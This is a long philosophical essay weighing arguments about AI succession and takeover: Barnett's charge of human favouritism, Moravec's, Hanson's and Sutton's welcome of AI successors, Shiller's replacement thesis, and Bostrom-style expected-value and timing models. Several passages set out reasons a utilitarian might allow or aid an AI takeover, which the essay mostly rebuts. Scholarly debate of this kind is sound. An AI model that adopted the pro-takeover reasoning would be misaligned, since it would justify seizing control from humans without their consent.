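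To show that most people don't really hold this view, Barnett imagines a choice between two scenarios. In one, everyone alive gets another hundred years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, after which sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans replace them. Barnett expects most people to prefer the utopia, even though it ends in human extinction. He is probably right, but because the example contrasts a century of bliss with two years of misery, it shows only that there are limits to what people would sacrifice to preserve the species. A fairer test would give the living the same lives in both scenarios and vary only who came next, and many people might then choose the humans.

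A critic can also prefer human control without valuing the species. One commenter on Barnett's 2025 argument said AIs probably wouldn't care about what humans care about, so a universe under their control would be worse "by our lights". Barnett asked whose lights these were, since humans disagree with one another. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the phrase sounds.

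That substitution works against somebody who thinks values are good *because* humans hold them. It works less well against somebody who cares about things like friendship and the absence of torture, and who thinks humans are more likely than AIs to bring them about. They would choose an AI that cared about those things over a human tyrant who didn't. Soares seems to be in this position, since he would count it as a win if strange artificial minds filled the future and had fun. So does the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Sutton that we would hardly feel comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis merely because they were human.

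Hanson makes a similar accusation to Barnett's. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), a *Quillette* essay, he attributes our readiness to "other" AIs partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the argument, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, people fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder everyone and to want things that would make the future worthless. In this argument, both beliefs are false, so the extra fear must be favouritism towards one's own group. Carlsmith points out that the real disagreement is over whether the beliefs are false. If AIs are in fact more likely to kill everyone, fearing them more for that reason is not prejudice.

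Barnett's charge is best understood as one of inconsistency. He doesn't believe in objective moral truths and says that no moral view is objectively more reasonable than another. He therefore can't tell people who love humanity that they are mistaken, only that they shouldn't present that love as impartial utilitarianism. It is uncertain how many people this charge applies to. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied in the *Quick takes* thread that relatively few effective altruists are strict hedonistic utilitarians. Another critic said outright that human civilisation continuing matters more than an AI civilisation that killed everybody.

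### Welcoming the successors

Barnett mostly argues that AIs might be about as good as we are. Other writers argue that AI successors could be better, or at least that we should be proud of them.

The roboticist Hans Moravec was an early and influential example. In passages from *Mind Children* (1988) on organism.earth, he writes that genes and culture both carry information from one generation to the next. People store culture in brains, libraries and now computers. Culture still needs human bodies, he argues, but once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, it will pass directly from machine to machine, and our DNA will be "out of a job". He writes that the human race will be "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but insists that this is not oblivion. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he adds that one could see the result as "a worthy successor" to humanity or as humanity transforming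 itself.

Moravec made the comparison with generations long before Barnett did, saying in a 1995 interview with *Wired* that robots would no more mean our extinction than a generation of children means the extinction of its parents. He expected the change to come peacefully through the market, as people chose to buy better and better robots. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) describes a long and comfortable retirement for the human race, in which governments would tax robot-run companies and pay everyone a pension, with the retirement age falling gradually towards birth. Robots wouldn't get the vote, and engineers would build the law into their characters so that they had no wish to cheat. In *Robot* (1999), he called intelligent machines children of our minds that would "share our goals and values". His optimism therefore doesn't extend to misaligned AIs, which are the case that matters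 here.

Hanson takes the family metaphor literally. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), also for *Quillette*, he defines a person's "genes" as whatever shapes the behaviour of that person and their descendants. He says most of these have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He argues that we are now giving AIs our tendencies towards laughter, love, music, law and liberty, and that AIs will pass these on to the AIs they build. He concludes that AIs are our descendants and that an instinct to fight them is an evolutionary mistake.

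Hanson compares the fear of AI to a proposal that nobody should leave the Earth in case people living in space one day outnumber and kill those who stayed behind. He argues that before any space people exist, evolution gives us no general reason to favour one set of descendants over another. He accepts that once both groups exist, it might make sense to take sides. But a takeover would happen at that stage, when humans and AIs both exist and one is attacking the other. It's also unclear why evolution should guide anyone's ethics, since natural selection favours whatever leaves descendants, including many cruel things.

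In his interview with Patel, Sutton argues in four steps that succession to AIs or augmented humans is inevitable: no single authority runs the world on humanity's behalf, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain power and resources over time. This argument doesn't show that succession would be good, and Sutton told Patel that some of the possible outcomes are bad. He welcomes succession because he sees the universe as moving from dust to stars, then to life, and now to beings that other beings have designed and can understand. He says we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate what they achieve.

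Sutton has been more emphatic elsewhere. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* recommends embracing AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", and *Experience beats knowledge*, in NUS News, reports that he told an audience in Singapore the result would be an "unalloyed good". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he also thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves. Moravec, by contrast, had few qualms about "disenfranchised bondage" for robots designed to enjoy it.

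Patel suggested that we might treat AIs as sensible parents treat children. Such parents try to raise an honest person who would refuse to do serious harm, without planning the child's whole career. Sutton wondered whether there are any values everyone can agree on, and added his own principle that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people. By that standard he would have to condemn an AI takeover, however impressive the resulting civilisation.

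The most careful philosophical argument is in Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in *Bioethics*. He starts from the principle, which many people accept, that we shouldn't make ourselves better off when future generations would lose far more than we gain. This holds even if our choice changes who those future people are. For example, it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by causing severe global warming, even though the people who suffered from it would owe their existence to our decision.

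Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept that we ought to make future generations much better off when we can do so with little sacrifice. Since almost any large choice changes who will exist, a duty not to lower future welfare can't be owed to particular people, so it must be a duty not to choose a lower overall level of welfare over a higher one. That is hard to distinguish from a duty to choose the higher level.

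He then assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant trait we like, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, hopeless cravings and physical decline. These beings could have much better lives than ours and use fewer resources. Shiller concludes that the good and decent thing would be to arrange our own extinction and leave the Earth's resources to them. He doesn't want anyone to commit suicide or to force extinction on others. Humans could have fewer children in each generation, and the last of us would have artificial companions.

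Shiller answers three objections:

- Perhaps struggle and limitation make life worth living. We could give artificial beings whatever limitations are good for them, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had exactly the right ones.
- We might improve humans instead. Shiller thinks it would be easier to start afresh than to repair bodies and minds that nobody designed for repair, and humans would still need food and space.
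- Losing humans might make the world less diverse. Artificial beings could differ from one another far more than we do, and a few small human communities could remain.

He admits that some readers will take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They might deny, for instance, that we could ever know whether artificial minds are conscious, or that we owe future generations very much.

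Even if every step is sound, the argument doesn't support a takeover. It depends on the makers of artificial minds getting the traits they choose, which is close to assuming that they have solved alignment. It can also make a takeover look worse. If well-designed successors would have far better lives than ours, and humans who kept control might one day create them, then a future under human control is worth more than we thought. AIs that seized power with aims nobody had chosen could destroy that possibility. A supporter of Shiller's thesis could therefore favour a ten-year delay, because careful replacement could still happen afterwards.

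Enthusiasm for succession hasn't died out. In *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, the journalist Laura Spinney (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host marvelled that his guests were in the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. But he expected people to upload their minds to computers, which wouldn't be an AI takeover. Spinney also relies on one guest's paraphrase, so the story is weak evidence of what people in the industry believe.

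Someone might still hold that AIs would create a better future than ours even if they took power by force. Suppose the AI-run future would be worth one and a half times as much as the human-run one, so that $d$ is −0.5. Cutting the risk of takeover from 2% to 1% would then lose 0.5% of the human-run future's value in expectation. For a civilisation that would last a billion years, that is equivalent to losing five million years, and the loss from the ten-year wait is trivial by comparison. The stakes are astronomical again, but now a total utilitarian has an overwhelming reason to let the takeover happen, or even to help it along. Shiller and Sutton would refuse to do either because nobody consented. A total utilitarian can't give that reason much weight, since on their view consent matters only for its effects on welfare.

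So a total utilitarian who accepts Bostrom's numbers can't reach Barnett's conclusion just by doubting that AIs would be worse. They would also have to think the expected values of the two futures are almost exactly equal. Barnett doesn't depend wholly on this near-equality, because he isn't a strict total utilitarian and chooses to give substantial extra weight to people who already exist.

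## Why a small difference in long-run value could decide the matter

Simple arithmetic shows how close to equal the two futures would have to be. For anyone who adds up welfare, the expected loss from a takeover has two parts:

$$\text{expected loss} = N + d \times V$$

$N$ is the number of living people the takeover would kill. $V$ is the value of a human-run future, measured in lives, and $d$ is the share of it that the takeover would destroy, leaving aside the deaths that $N$ already counts. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster could hold $10^{23}$ people at one time. With that figure for $V$, and with everyone now alive killed, the two parts are equal when

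$$d = \frac{8 \times 10^{9}}{10^{23}} = 8 \times 10^{-14}$$

The long-run loss would therefore exceed the loss of everyone alive if the AI-run future were worse than the human-run one by more than one part in 12.5 trillion. One part in 12.5 trillion of the distance from the Earth to the Sun is a little over a centimetre.

If anything, this comparison gives too much weight to people now alive. It treats each death as the loss of a whole life, though most victims would have lived part of theirs already, and it counts only one generation of the people who might come later. If people lived for a century each, a civilisation that lasted a billion years would have ten million such generations, and $V$ would be $10^{30}$ lives. The argument doesn't depend on settling space either. Ten billion people living on Earth for a billion years would add up to $10^{17}$ lives, and the break-even $d$ would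 be $8 \times 10^{-8}$. The break-even $d$ reaches 8% only if $V$ is as low as 100 billion lives, roughly the number of people born so far.

The formula works only if $V$ is positive. If a human-run future held as much misery as happiness, a share of its value would be meaningless, and we would have to compare the total value of each future directly.

Nick Beckstead, then a philosopher at Oxford, made the general point behind this formula in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013). Bostrom had suggested a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Beckstead argued that Bostrom's reasoning instead supports caring about any lasting change in civilisation's course. The waste could come from a lower quality of life, Beckstead's other variable, as well as from fewer people.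 An AI-run future with a $d$ of 0.05 falls below both of Greaves's thresholds for an existential catastrophe, so it would be acceptable under a rule concerned only with such catastrophes. It would still be a loss equivalent to $5 \times 10^{21}$ people.

### The ten-year delay in the long run

The earlier calculation for the ten-year delay, which cuts the risk of takeover from 2% to 1%, assumed that $d$ was 1. If we leave $d$ open, the expected value of the same billion-year future is $V(1 - 0.02d)$ without the delay and $V(1 - 10^{-8})(1 - 0.01d)$ with it. Ignoring a negligible product, a total utilitarian should accept the delay if

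$$0.01 \times d > 10^{-8}, \quad \text{so} \quad d > 10^{-6}$$

An AI-run future that was one part in a million worse than ours would be enough. Other values of $d$ justify longer or shorter delays:

| Value difference $d$ | Long-run loss from a takeover, in people alive at one time | Longest delay worth accepting to remove one percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{23}$ | 10 million years |
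| 0.5 | $5 \times 10^{22}$ | 5 million years |
| 0.01 | $10^{21}$ | 100,000 years |
| $10^{-6}$ | $10^{17}$ | 10 years |
| $8 \times 10^{-14}$ | 8 billion | 25 seconds |

Deaths among people now alive hardly affect this calculation. With $V$ at $10^{30}$ lives, the ten-year delay loses $10^{22}$ lives, and removing one percentage point of risk gains $10^{28} \times d$. The lower risk also spares 80 million living people in expectation, while others die waiting for better medicine. Even in the unrealistic case that the delay killed all eight billion people now alive and spared nobody, the break-even $d$ would rise by only $8 \times 10^{-19}$, less than a trillionth of its size.

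The threshold could be much higher if delay also exposed the whole future to another danger. If waiting ten years added a 0.01% chance of an unrelated disaster ending civilisation, perhaps because advanced AI would have helped to prevent it, the expected loss from delay would be about $10^{-4}$ of the future instead of $10^{-8}$, and $d$ would have to exceed 0.01. The one-in-a-million figure therefore assumes that waiting is otherwise safe. For a critic of delay who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic, hazards of this kind would be a stronger argument than deaths from ageing.

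### Size and sign

None of this shows that $d$ is positive, and if it is negative, the same enormous numbers count in favour of takeover.

It also matters that $d$ is an expectation. Two futures can be utterly different while $d$ is zero. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AIs would build a future worth nothing, and a 50% chance that theirs would be worth twice as much as ours. Then

$$d = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0$$

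In either case, a takeover would change the value of the future by as much as extinction would. Yet a total utilitarian who had to decide today would have no long-run reason to prevent it or to bring it about. Suppose instead that AIs would certainly build a civilisation identical to a human one except that each life would be 1% less good. The two futures are almost the same, but $d$ is 0.01, so a delay of up to 100,000 years would be worthwhile.

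So people who think a takeover would mainly harm the living don't have to claim that AIs would resemble us. They could accept that the two futures might be very different, as long as the chances of a better future and a worse one balance.

### Whether ignorance makes the futures equal

When a critic said we should at least be very uncertain about the relative value of AIs and humans, Barnett answered that an AI civilisation could be far more valuable than ours or far less, and that we have little information about which. He thinks we should suspend judgement until better evidence arrives.

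Even slight evidence in either direction upsets an exact balance. In the example with even chances of a worthless future and one twice as good, raising the chance of a worthless future to 51% raises $d$ to 0.02, which is 20,000 times the break-even value for the ten-year delay. To keep $d$ within a millionth of zero, that chance would have to lie between 49.99995% and 50.00005%, and nobody can estimate the prospects of an AI civilisation that precisely.

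In his debate with Shah, Barnett said that a 60% probability that AIs would be less utilitarian than humans would fit what he had written, since 60% is not far from 50%. That is fair in ordinary conversation. But suppose AIs have a 60% chance of doing worse than humans and a 40% chance of doing better, by a tenth of $V$ in each case. Then $d$ is again 0.02, and a total utilitarian should accept a delay of up to 200,000 years to remove one percentage point of risk.

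Barnett could reply that the amounts matter as well as the odds. If there were a 90% chance that the AI-run future would be worthless and a 10% chance that it would be worth ten times as much as ours, $d$ would be zero even though AIs would probably do much worse. He does suggest that AIs might have more welfare than humans for a given amount of energy or matter, so that doubts about whether they would be conscious can't settle the comparison. This is a good reason not to infer the sign of $d$ by counting the arguments on each side, but it doesn't mean that the amounts cancel out.

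Perhaps zero is the right estimate for someone who knows so little. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) explains when this reasoning works. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, and those children's lives have effects for thousands of years. Some of those effects will matter far more than the help did. But for every story in which helping her leads to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. We should give both stories equal credence, so the unforeseeable effects add nothing to the expected difference between helping and not helping.

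Greaves contrasts this with what she calls complex cluelessness, where we have specific reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. Saving children affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical. Greaves says that no remotely plausible principle requires us to give a claim and its denial equal credence whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

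An AI takeover is a complex case. The reasons to think that AIs might absorb human ideals in training are nothing like the reasons to think that they might feel no pleasure. Someone can still weigh all the considerations and guess that $d$ is zero, but that is as definite as a guess of 0.02 and needs as much defence.

Barnett made a better point when he warned Shah to be very cautious about basing hugely consequential decisions on weak intuitions. He may be right that weak evidence shouldn't have this much influence. But anyone who agrees has to change part of the reasoning that gives it that influence, because ignorance alone doesn't remove it.

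### Credences too vague to give a sign

One possible change is to stop requiring a single estimate of $d$. Greaves explores the idea that, in cases of complex cluelessness, a rational person's beliefs form a set of probability functions, one for each way of weighing the evidence that the evidence allows. Such a person might have estimates of $d$ from −0.3 to 0.8 and no grounds for picking one or averaging them.

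Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, considers how to act on such beliefs and thinks the maximality rule is plausible. Under this rule, one option is better than another only if it has higher expected value on *every* function in the set. The ten-year delay is far better than going ahead on the estimates that put $d$ at 0.8, but far worse on those that put it at −0.3. Neither option is better overall, so both are permissible.

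This is different from an exact tie. If new evidence raised every estimate of $d$ by 0.02, it would break a tie, but a range from −0.3 to 0.8 would become −0.28 to 0.82, which still includes both signs. So the small pieces of evidence that refute Barnett's appeal to symmetry may not settle the question for someone with vague beliefs. This holds only if their estimates include both signs. Someone whose estimates run from 0.01 to 0.9 is very unsure how bad a takeover would be, but should still support the delay because every estimate favours it.

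Even if the range includes both signs, the result isn't what Barnett wants. Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between a charity that protects children from malaria and one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. He argues that someone who cares only about doing the most good needn't prefer the malaria charity, because the indirect effects of both are so large and so hard to predict. The same reasoning applies to takeover. Eight billion deaths are tiny compared with $d \times V$ whether $d$ is −0.3 or 0.8, so a total utilitarian with these beliefs needn't prefer preventing a takeover, even if that would save everyone now alive.

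To let those deaths decide the matter, Barnett would have to add a principle that we may set long-run effects aside when we can't tell whether they are good or bad. He suggests something similar in a footnote, saying that if we can't reliably influence the distant future, perhaps we should concentrate on the near future, which we can influence. Many people would find that sensible, but the principle adds to total utilitarianism and doesn't follow from vague beliefs.

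The vagueness itself is also open to doubt. Greaves admits that the sceptics may be right that a rational person settles on definite probabilities, which leaves nothing special to explain. She also notes that everyday decisions have the same structure. Governments deciding whether to go to war and couples deciding whether to have children face strong, dissimilar arguments on both sides, and most people manage to use their judgement without feeling paralysed. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats the problem as one of fragile estimates, which we would expect to revise a good deal if we thought or learned more. A fragile estimate is still positive or negative, and its fragility is mainly a reason to investigate further before doing anything irreversible.

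The maximality rule also has a technical fault. With three or more options, it can permit one that is not the best on any of the probability functions, because a different rival beats it on each. Mogensen accepts that this is a drawback, but thinks the alternatives also have problems. Greaves considers a stricter rule, which permits an option only if no alternative beats it on any function in the set. That rule would forbid both delaying AI and not delaying it.

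Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that effects on the far future matter most in some of today's most important decisions. They consider five versions of the cluelessness objection, including one based on imprecise beliefs and one based on aversion to unknown odds, and conclude that none defeats their argument.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Others accept that $d$ is either positive or negative but still refuse to let it decide the matter, because the same reasoning seems able to justify anything. Philosophers call this a worry about fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, however small, some prize is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the sure benefit.

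In Wilkinson's example, you have \$2,000 to give away. One charity would certainly save a person from malaria. The other studies how to run computers on an exotic form of matter, and your donation has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. If you maximise expected value, you should fund the research even if its chance of success is 1 in $10^{100}$. Wilkinson's first reaction is that this can't be right.

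Whether the case for delaying AI is fanatical depends on where $d$ comes from. One percentage point of takeover risk is not a tiny probability. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper illustrates the worry with \$1 billion spent on AI alignment for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and one percentage point is a thousand times larger than that. If $d$ is 0.02 because the odds of a worthless future are 51% instead of 50%, the argument involves no tiny probabilities. But if $d$ is $10^{-6}$ because the AI-run future has a one-in-a-million chance of being worthless and would otherwise be as good as ours, the delay has only a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of making the difference. The charge of fanaticism is much more natural in that case, and it is strongest close to the break-even point.

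One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore very small probabilities. Wilkinson is wary of the intuitions behind this, because people handle even moderate probabilities badly. He cites research in which many respondents rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk, and other research in which subjects wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. The ten-year delay would also remove a 1% risk.

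The other standard remedy is to put a ceiling on value, so that each extra billion lives adds less than the one before. Perhaps surprisingly, this doesn't help the opponents of delay. Let the utility of a future with $x$ lives be

$$u(x) = \frac{x}{x + k}$$

which never exceeds 1 and reaches a half when there are $k$ lives. If both futures are much larger than $k$, then a takeover loses about $\frac{k}{V} \times \frac{d}{1-d}$ of utility and ten years of waiting loses about $\frac{k}{V} \times 10^{-8}$. The factor $k/V$ cancels when we compare them, and the break-even $d$ is still about one in a million. When $d$ is 0.5, the ceiling makes the delay look twice as good as before. In Wilkinson's example, a vast future is a long shot that we would have to pay for. A takeover threatens a vast future that, in the example of the delay, we would probably get otherwise, and a ceiling makes us more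 cautious about losing it. The ceiling would count against delay only if the vast future were itself very unlikely.

Ceilings have other problems. If the total includes everyone who has ever lived, the importance of helping people today depends on how many happy lives there were in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant. Wilkinson argues that every way of rejecting fanaticism leads to some strange result, such as refusing attractive trade-offs or treating gambles with the same structure differently. Tarsney (*Against Anti-Fanaticism*, 2023) argues that we can't fully satisfy the intuition against fanaticism without giving up one of three very plausible principles. Two of these are that our preferences shouldn't run in a circle and that any outcome could be better or worse.

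Fanaticism also applies to disasters. It implies that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse (Russell 2021, *On two arguments for Fanaticism*). A very small chance that AIs would fill galaxies with suffering could then dominate $d$. Someone who finds this absurd has reason to distrust the formula when $d$ is minute, but would need a different reason to dismiss a $d$ of 0.1.

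### Limiting what the far future can count for

Bostrom acknowledged that people who combine utilitarianism with other moral commitments might or might not reach his conclusion, depending on what those commitments are. Barnett holds a mixed view of this kind, giving extra weight to people already alive.

Giving each future person less weight changes very little. If a future life counts for 1% as much as a present one, the $d$ at which the long-run loss equals eight billion deaths rises from $8 \times 10^{-14}$ to $8 \times 10^{-12}$. Someone who is 99% sure that future lives don't count, and who multiplies each moral view's stakes by its probability, gets the same result. For people now alive to matter in the comparison, a mixed view needs a cap that applies only to the far future and limits its total weight, however many people it might contain.

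Suppose the value of the future is capped at the equivalent of 100 billion present lives. If a takeover killed everyone, the deaths of people now alive would then outweigh the loss to the future unless $d$ exceeded 0.08. In the delay example, removing one percentage point of risk would save 80 million living people in expectation, plus the equivalent of a billion lives multiplied by $d$, for a total of 580 million if $d$ is 0.5. Losing ten years of the future would be equivalent to losing only 1,000 lives. Whether the delay was worthwhile would then depend mostly on how many living people died because it postponed medical progress, which could also be hundreds of millions.

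The cap is obviously hard to choose. At 10 trillion lives, future people far outweigh present people unless $d$ is small. At one billion, the answer depends almost entirely on present people. The mixed view gives no basis for choosing the figure. The cap would also have to apply to suffering, or the risk of vast suffering would dominate again. An AI-run future with torture in every galaxy could then count for no more than 100 billion ruined lives. Some people will accept this. Most of us already limit what strangers can demand of us, and we couldn't justify the exact limits there either.

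### Keeping the choice open

Even someone whose best estimate of $d$ is zero may have a reason to keep humans in charge for now. A commenter on Barnett's 2024 post argued that total utilitarians should generally support alignment work, and possibly a pause, because of option value. If we learn that AIs are moral patients and that a future shaped by their values would be good, we can still hand control to them. AIs that had already seized power would be much harder to remove if we learned the opposite.

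Take once more the even chances that an AI-run future would be worth nothing or twice as much as one in which humans never hand over. Suppose humans keep control, study the question and then decide. Let $q$ be the chance that they hand over if the AI-run future would be the better one, and $e$ the chance that they hand over if it would be worthless. Compared with never handing over, the expected value of keeping control for now is

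$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + q) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - e) = 1 + \frac{q - e}{2}$$

An immediate takeover has an expected value of 1. If humans would always choose correctly whether to hand over control, keeping control is worth 1.5 and $d$ is a third. If they would hand over control 2% of the time when they should and 1% of the time when they shouldn't, keeping control is worth 1.005 and $d$ is about 0.005, which is still 5,000 times the break-even value for the ten-year delay. Complete uncertainty about AIs therefore no longer makes $d$ zero once we include the option to hand over control later in the value of a human-run future.

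Barnett replied that this reasoning arbitrarily prioritizes the values of the human species. He agreed with another commenter's more precise version of the objection, that waiting preserves option value, from your point of view, only if you expect humanity to share your outlook and make reasonable choices. In the formula, he doubts whether $q$ is larger than $e$. If profit and habit would decide the outcome regardless of what AIs were like, $q$ and $e$ would be equal and the option would be worth nothing. The option would have negative value if prejudice made people reject admirable successors while clever marketing persuaded them to accept empty ones.

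These are real possibilities, and human treatment of farm animals doesn't inspire confidence. But the option has value even if humans usually get the decision wrong, provided that favorable evidence about AIs makes humans slightly more likely to hand over control than unfavorable evidence does. It would be odd if centuries of argument and research did nothing to improve that decision.

Barnett asks why people who are happy to leave moral thinking to future humans with different values should not leave it to AIs, which might reach the same conclusions. AIs in power could also study ethics and change course, or create better successors, so a complete comparison would have to include their options as well as ours. Option value favours human control only if humans would respond better to what they learned than AIs that had taken power by force would, and that depends on what such AIs would want.

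A third commenter offered a version of the argument that doesn't depend on favoring humans over AIs. The commenter argued that we should preserve the range of possible futures, and that an early, crude AI that seized power might close off futures run by wiser AIs as well as those run by humans. So even someone who hopes that machines will eventually inherit the universe has a reason to care which machines take over first.

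Barnett also denies that waiting is neutral, because people now alive would keep aging and dying in the meantime. Those deaths barely change total long-run value, but on a view that puts existing people first, they are the main drawback of waiting.

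## The view that existing people come first

On a view that puts existing people first, a takeover is a limited catastrophe whatever the AIs do afterwards, because the long-run part of the expected loss, $d \times V$, drops out. That leaves only the harm to the roughly eight billion people now alive.

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) has a short section on utilitarians who hold a person-affecting view. It first assumes that nobody alive in 2003 would live long enough to enjoy the resources of space. In that case, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of roughly six billion people. Bostrom called this a large disaster, but roughly on the scale of poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important without overriding everything else.

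He then argued that some people now alive might survive into that future, for instance if somebody found a way to halt ageing. They would gain enormously from new technology, but only if it arrived before they died, so these utilitarians have to balance speed against safety. *Superintelligence 27*, a guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, lists the person-affecting perspective as a reason to favour speed.

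### A now-or-never choice

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) quantifies this balance. The working paper discusses superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and artificial general intelligence (AGI), and deliberately uses both terms loosely. It compares building such a system to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Doing nothing is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day.

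The simplest version is a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would lead to medicine that gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

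$$(1 - x) \times 1{,}400 > 40, \quad \text{so} \quad x < 97\%$$

This result comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

### How long to wait

The choice is rarely between now and never, because a later launch might be safer. In the next model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year while people keep dying of other causes. Let $m_0$ be the annual death rate before launch (1/40), $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and $r$ the rate at which the risk falls. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that we should wait until the risk has fallen to

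$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

Another year of safety work gains more than it loses in deaths only when the risk is above this level. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% of its current level each year, $r$ is about 0.105 and $P^*$ is about 19%. Someone who starts with a risk of 20% should therefore wait eight months, and someone who starts at 50% should wait 9.4 years.

The best wait is longest when progress is moderate. From a starting risk of 50%, it is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, 9.4 years at 10%, 3.9 years at 50% and 1.7 years at 90%. Waiting gains too little to be worth the deaths when progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough when progress is very fast because the work is soon done.

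Bostrom then adds three refinements:

- **Discounting.** Many people care less about the later years of their lives. With a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts for only about 33 years and one of 40 years for about 18, so there is much less to gain from a gamble.
- **Quality of life.** Life after a successful launch might be twice as good, which makes people more impatient for it.
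- **Diminishing returns.** Ten more years may matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would live for 1,390. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

Each row of the table adds one refinement to the row above. Throughout, safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. The waiting times come from Bostrom, and the now-or-never limits follow from the same formulas.

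| Model | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With life twice as good | 72% | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With diminishing returns | 61% | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

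The waits are longer than one might expect from a paper known for favoring haste, but the risk at launch is very high. In the last row, someone who starts with a 50% risk launches when the chance that everyone will die is still about one in five.

Many of these waits are too short because the model gives everybody the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which leaves an average of 40 years to live. With 8.2 billion people alive, that would mean 205 million deaths a year, but the actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Real people's risk of dying stays low for decades and then rises steeply. If we put the actual death rate of about 0.8% into the simplest timing model, $P^*$ falls from 19% to between 6% and 8%, and the best wait for a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to about a decade.

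Bostrom also thinks waiting would be more useful once developers have a system that is nearly ready, because they can test it directly and use it to help with safety work. In one scenario, AGI arrives in five years, and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. It then falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for a year, and more slowly later. If the risk today is 20%, the best pause after AGI arrives is about four months. If people could also speed up the first stage, the best plan would be to skip the five years entirely and launch after a pause of 1.3 years. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". These rates are guesses, though, and the case for speeding up depends on them.

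If developers use a threshold like $P^*$, sharing safety techniques with them may not always reduce existential risk. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that people who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Such a developer might hold back at a risk of 30% but go ahead if safety techniques lowered it to 15%.

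Bostrom doesn't present these conclusions as final. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations and the moral status of digital minds, and says that it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In the online discussion of the paper, he wrote that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that its implications are therefore worth knowing.

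### Trading extinction risk for wealth

Barnett's one-in-three threshold comes from Chad Jones's model, which starts by considering gains in wealth. Bostrom describes the model as a planner choosing how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant chance each year of causing extinction. The result depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable as people get richer.

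A stripped-down version with round numbers shows why. Suppose that consumption grows by 10% a year while the AI runs and stays level once it stops, and that each year of running it brings a 1% chance of extinction. Let a year of life today be worth 6 units, where one unit is the value of a year's consumption. If utility is logarithmic, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, however rich people already are. After $T$ years, a year of life is worth $6 + 0.1T$. Running the AI for one more year adds 0.1 to this and puts 1% of the total at risk, so the planner should stop when

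$$0.1 = 0.01 \times (6 + 0.1T), \quad \text{so} \quad T = 40$$

By then people are about 55 times richer if they have survived. The chance of survival is $e^{-0.4}$, or 67%, so the chance of extinction is about one in three.

Utility might instead have a ceiling, so that a year of life is worth $7 - e^{-0.1T}$. The first bit of growth is then worth as much as before, but no amount of wealth can raise a year's value above 7. In this case the planner should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. Even a single gamble for unlimited wealth would be worthwhile only if the risk were below one in seven. Most people who are already comfortable probably have preferences closer to this than to the logarithmic version, since they would hardly risk their lives to become 55 times richer.

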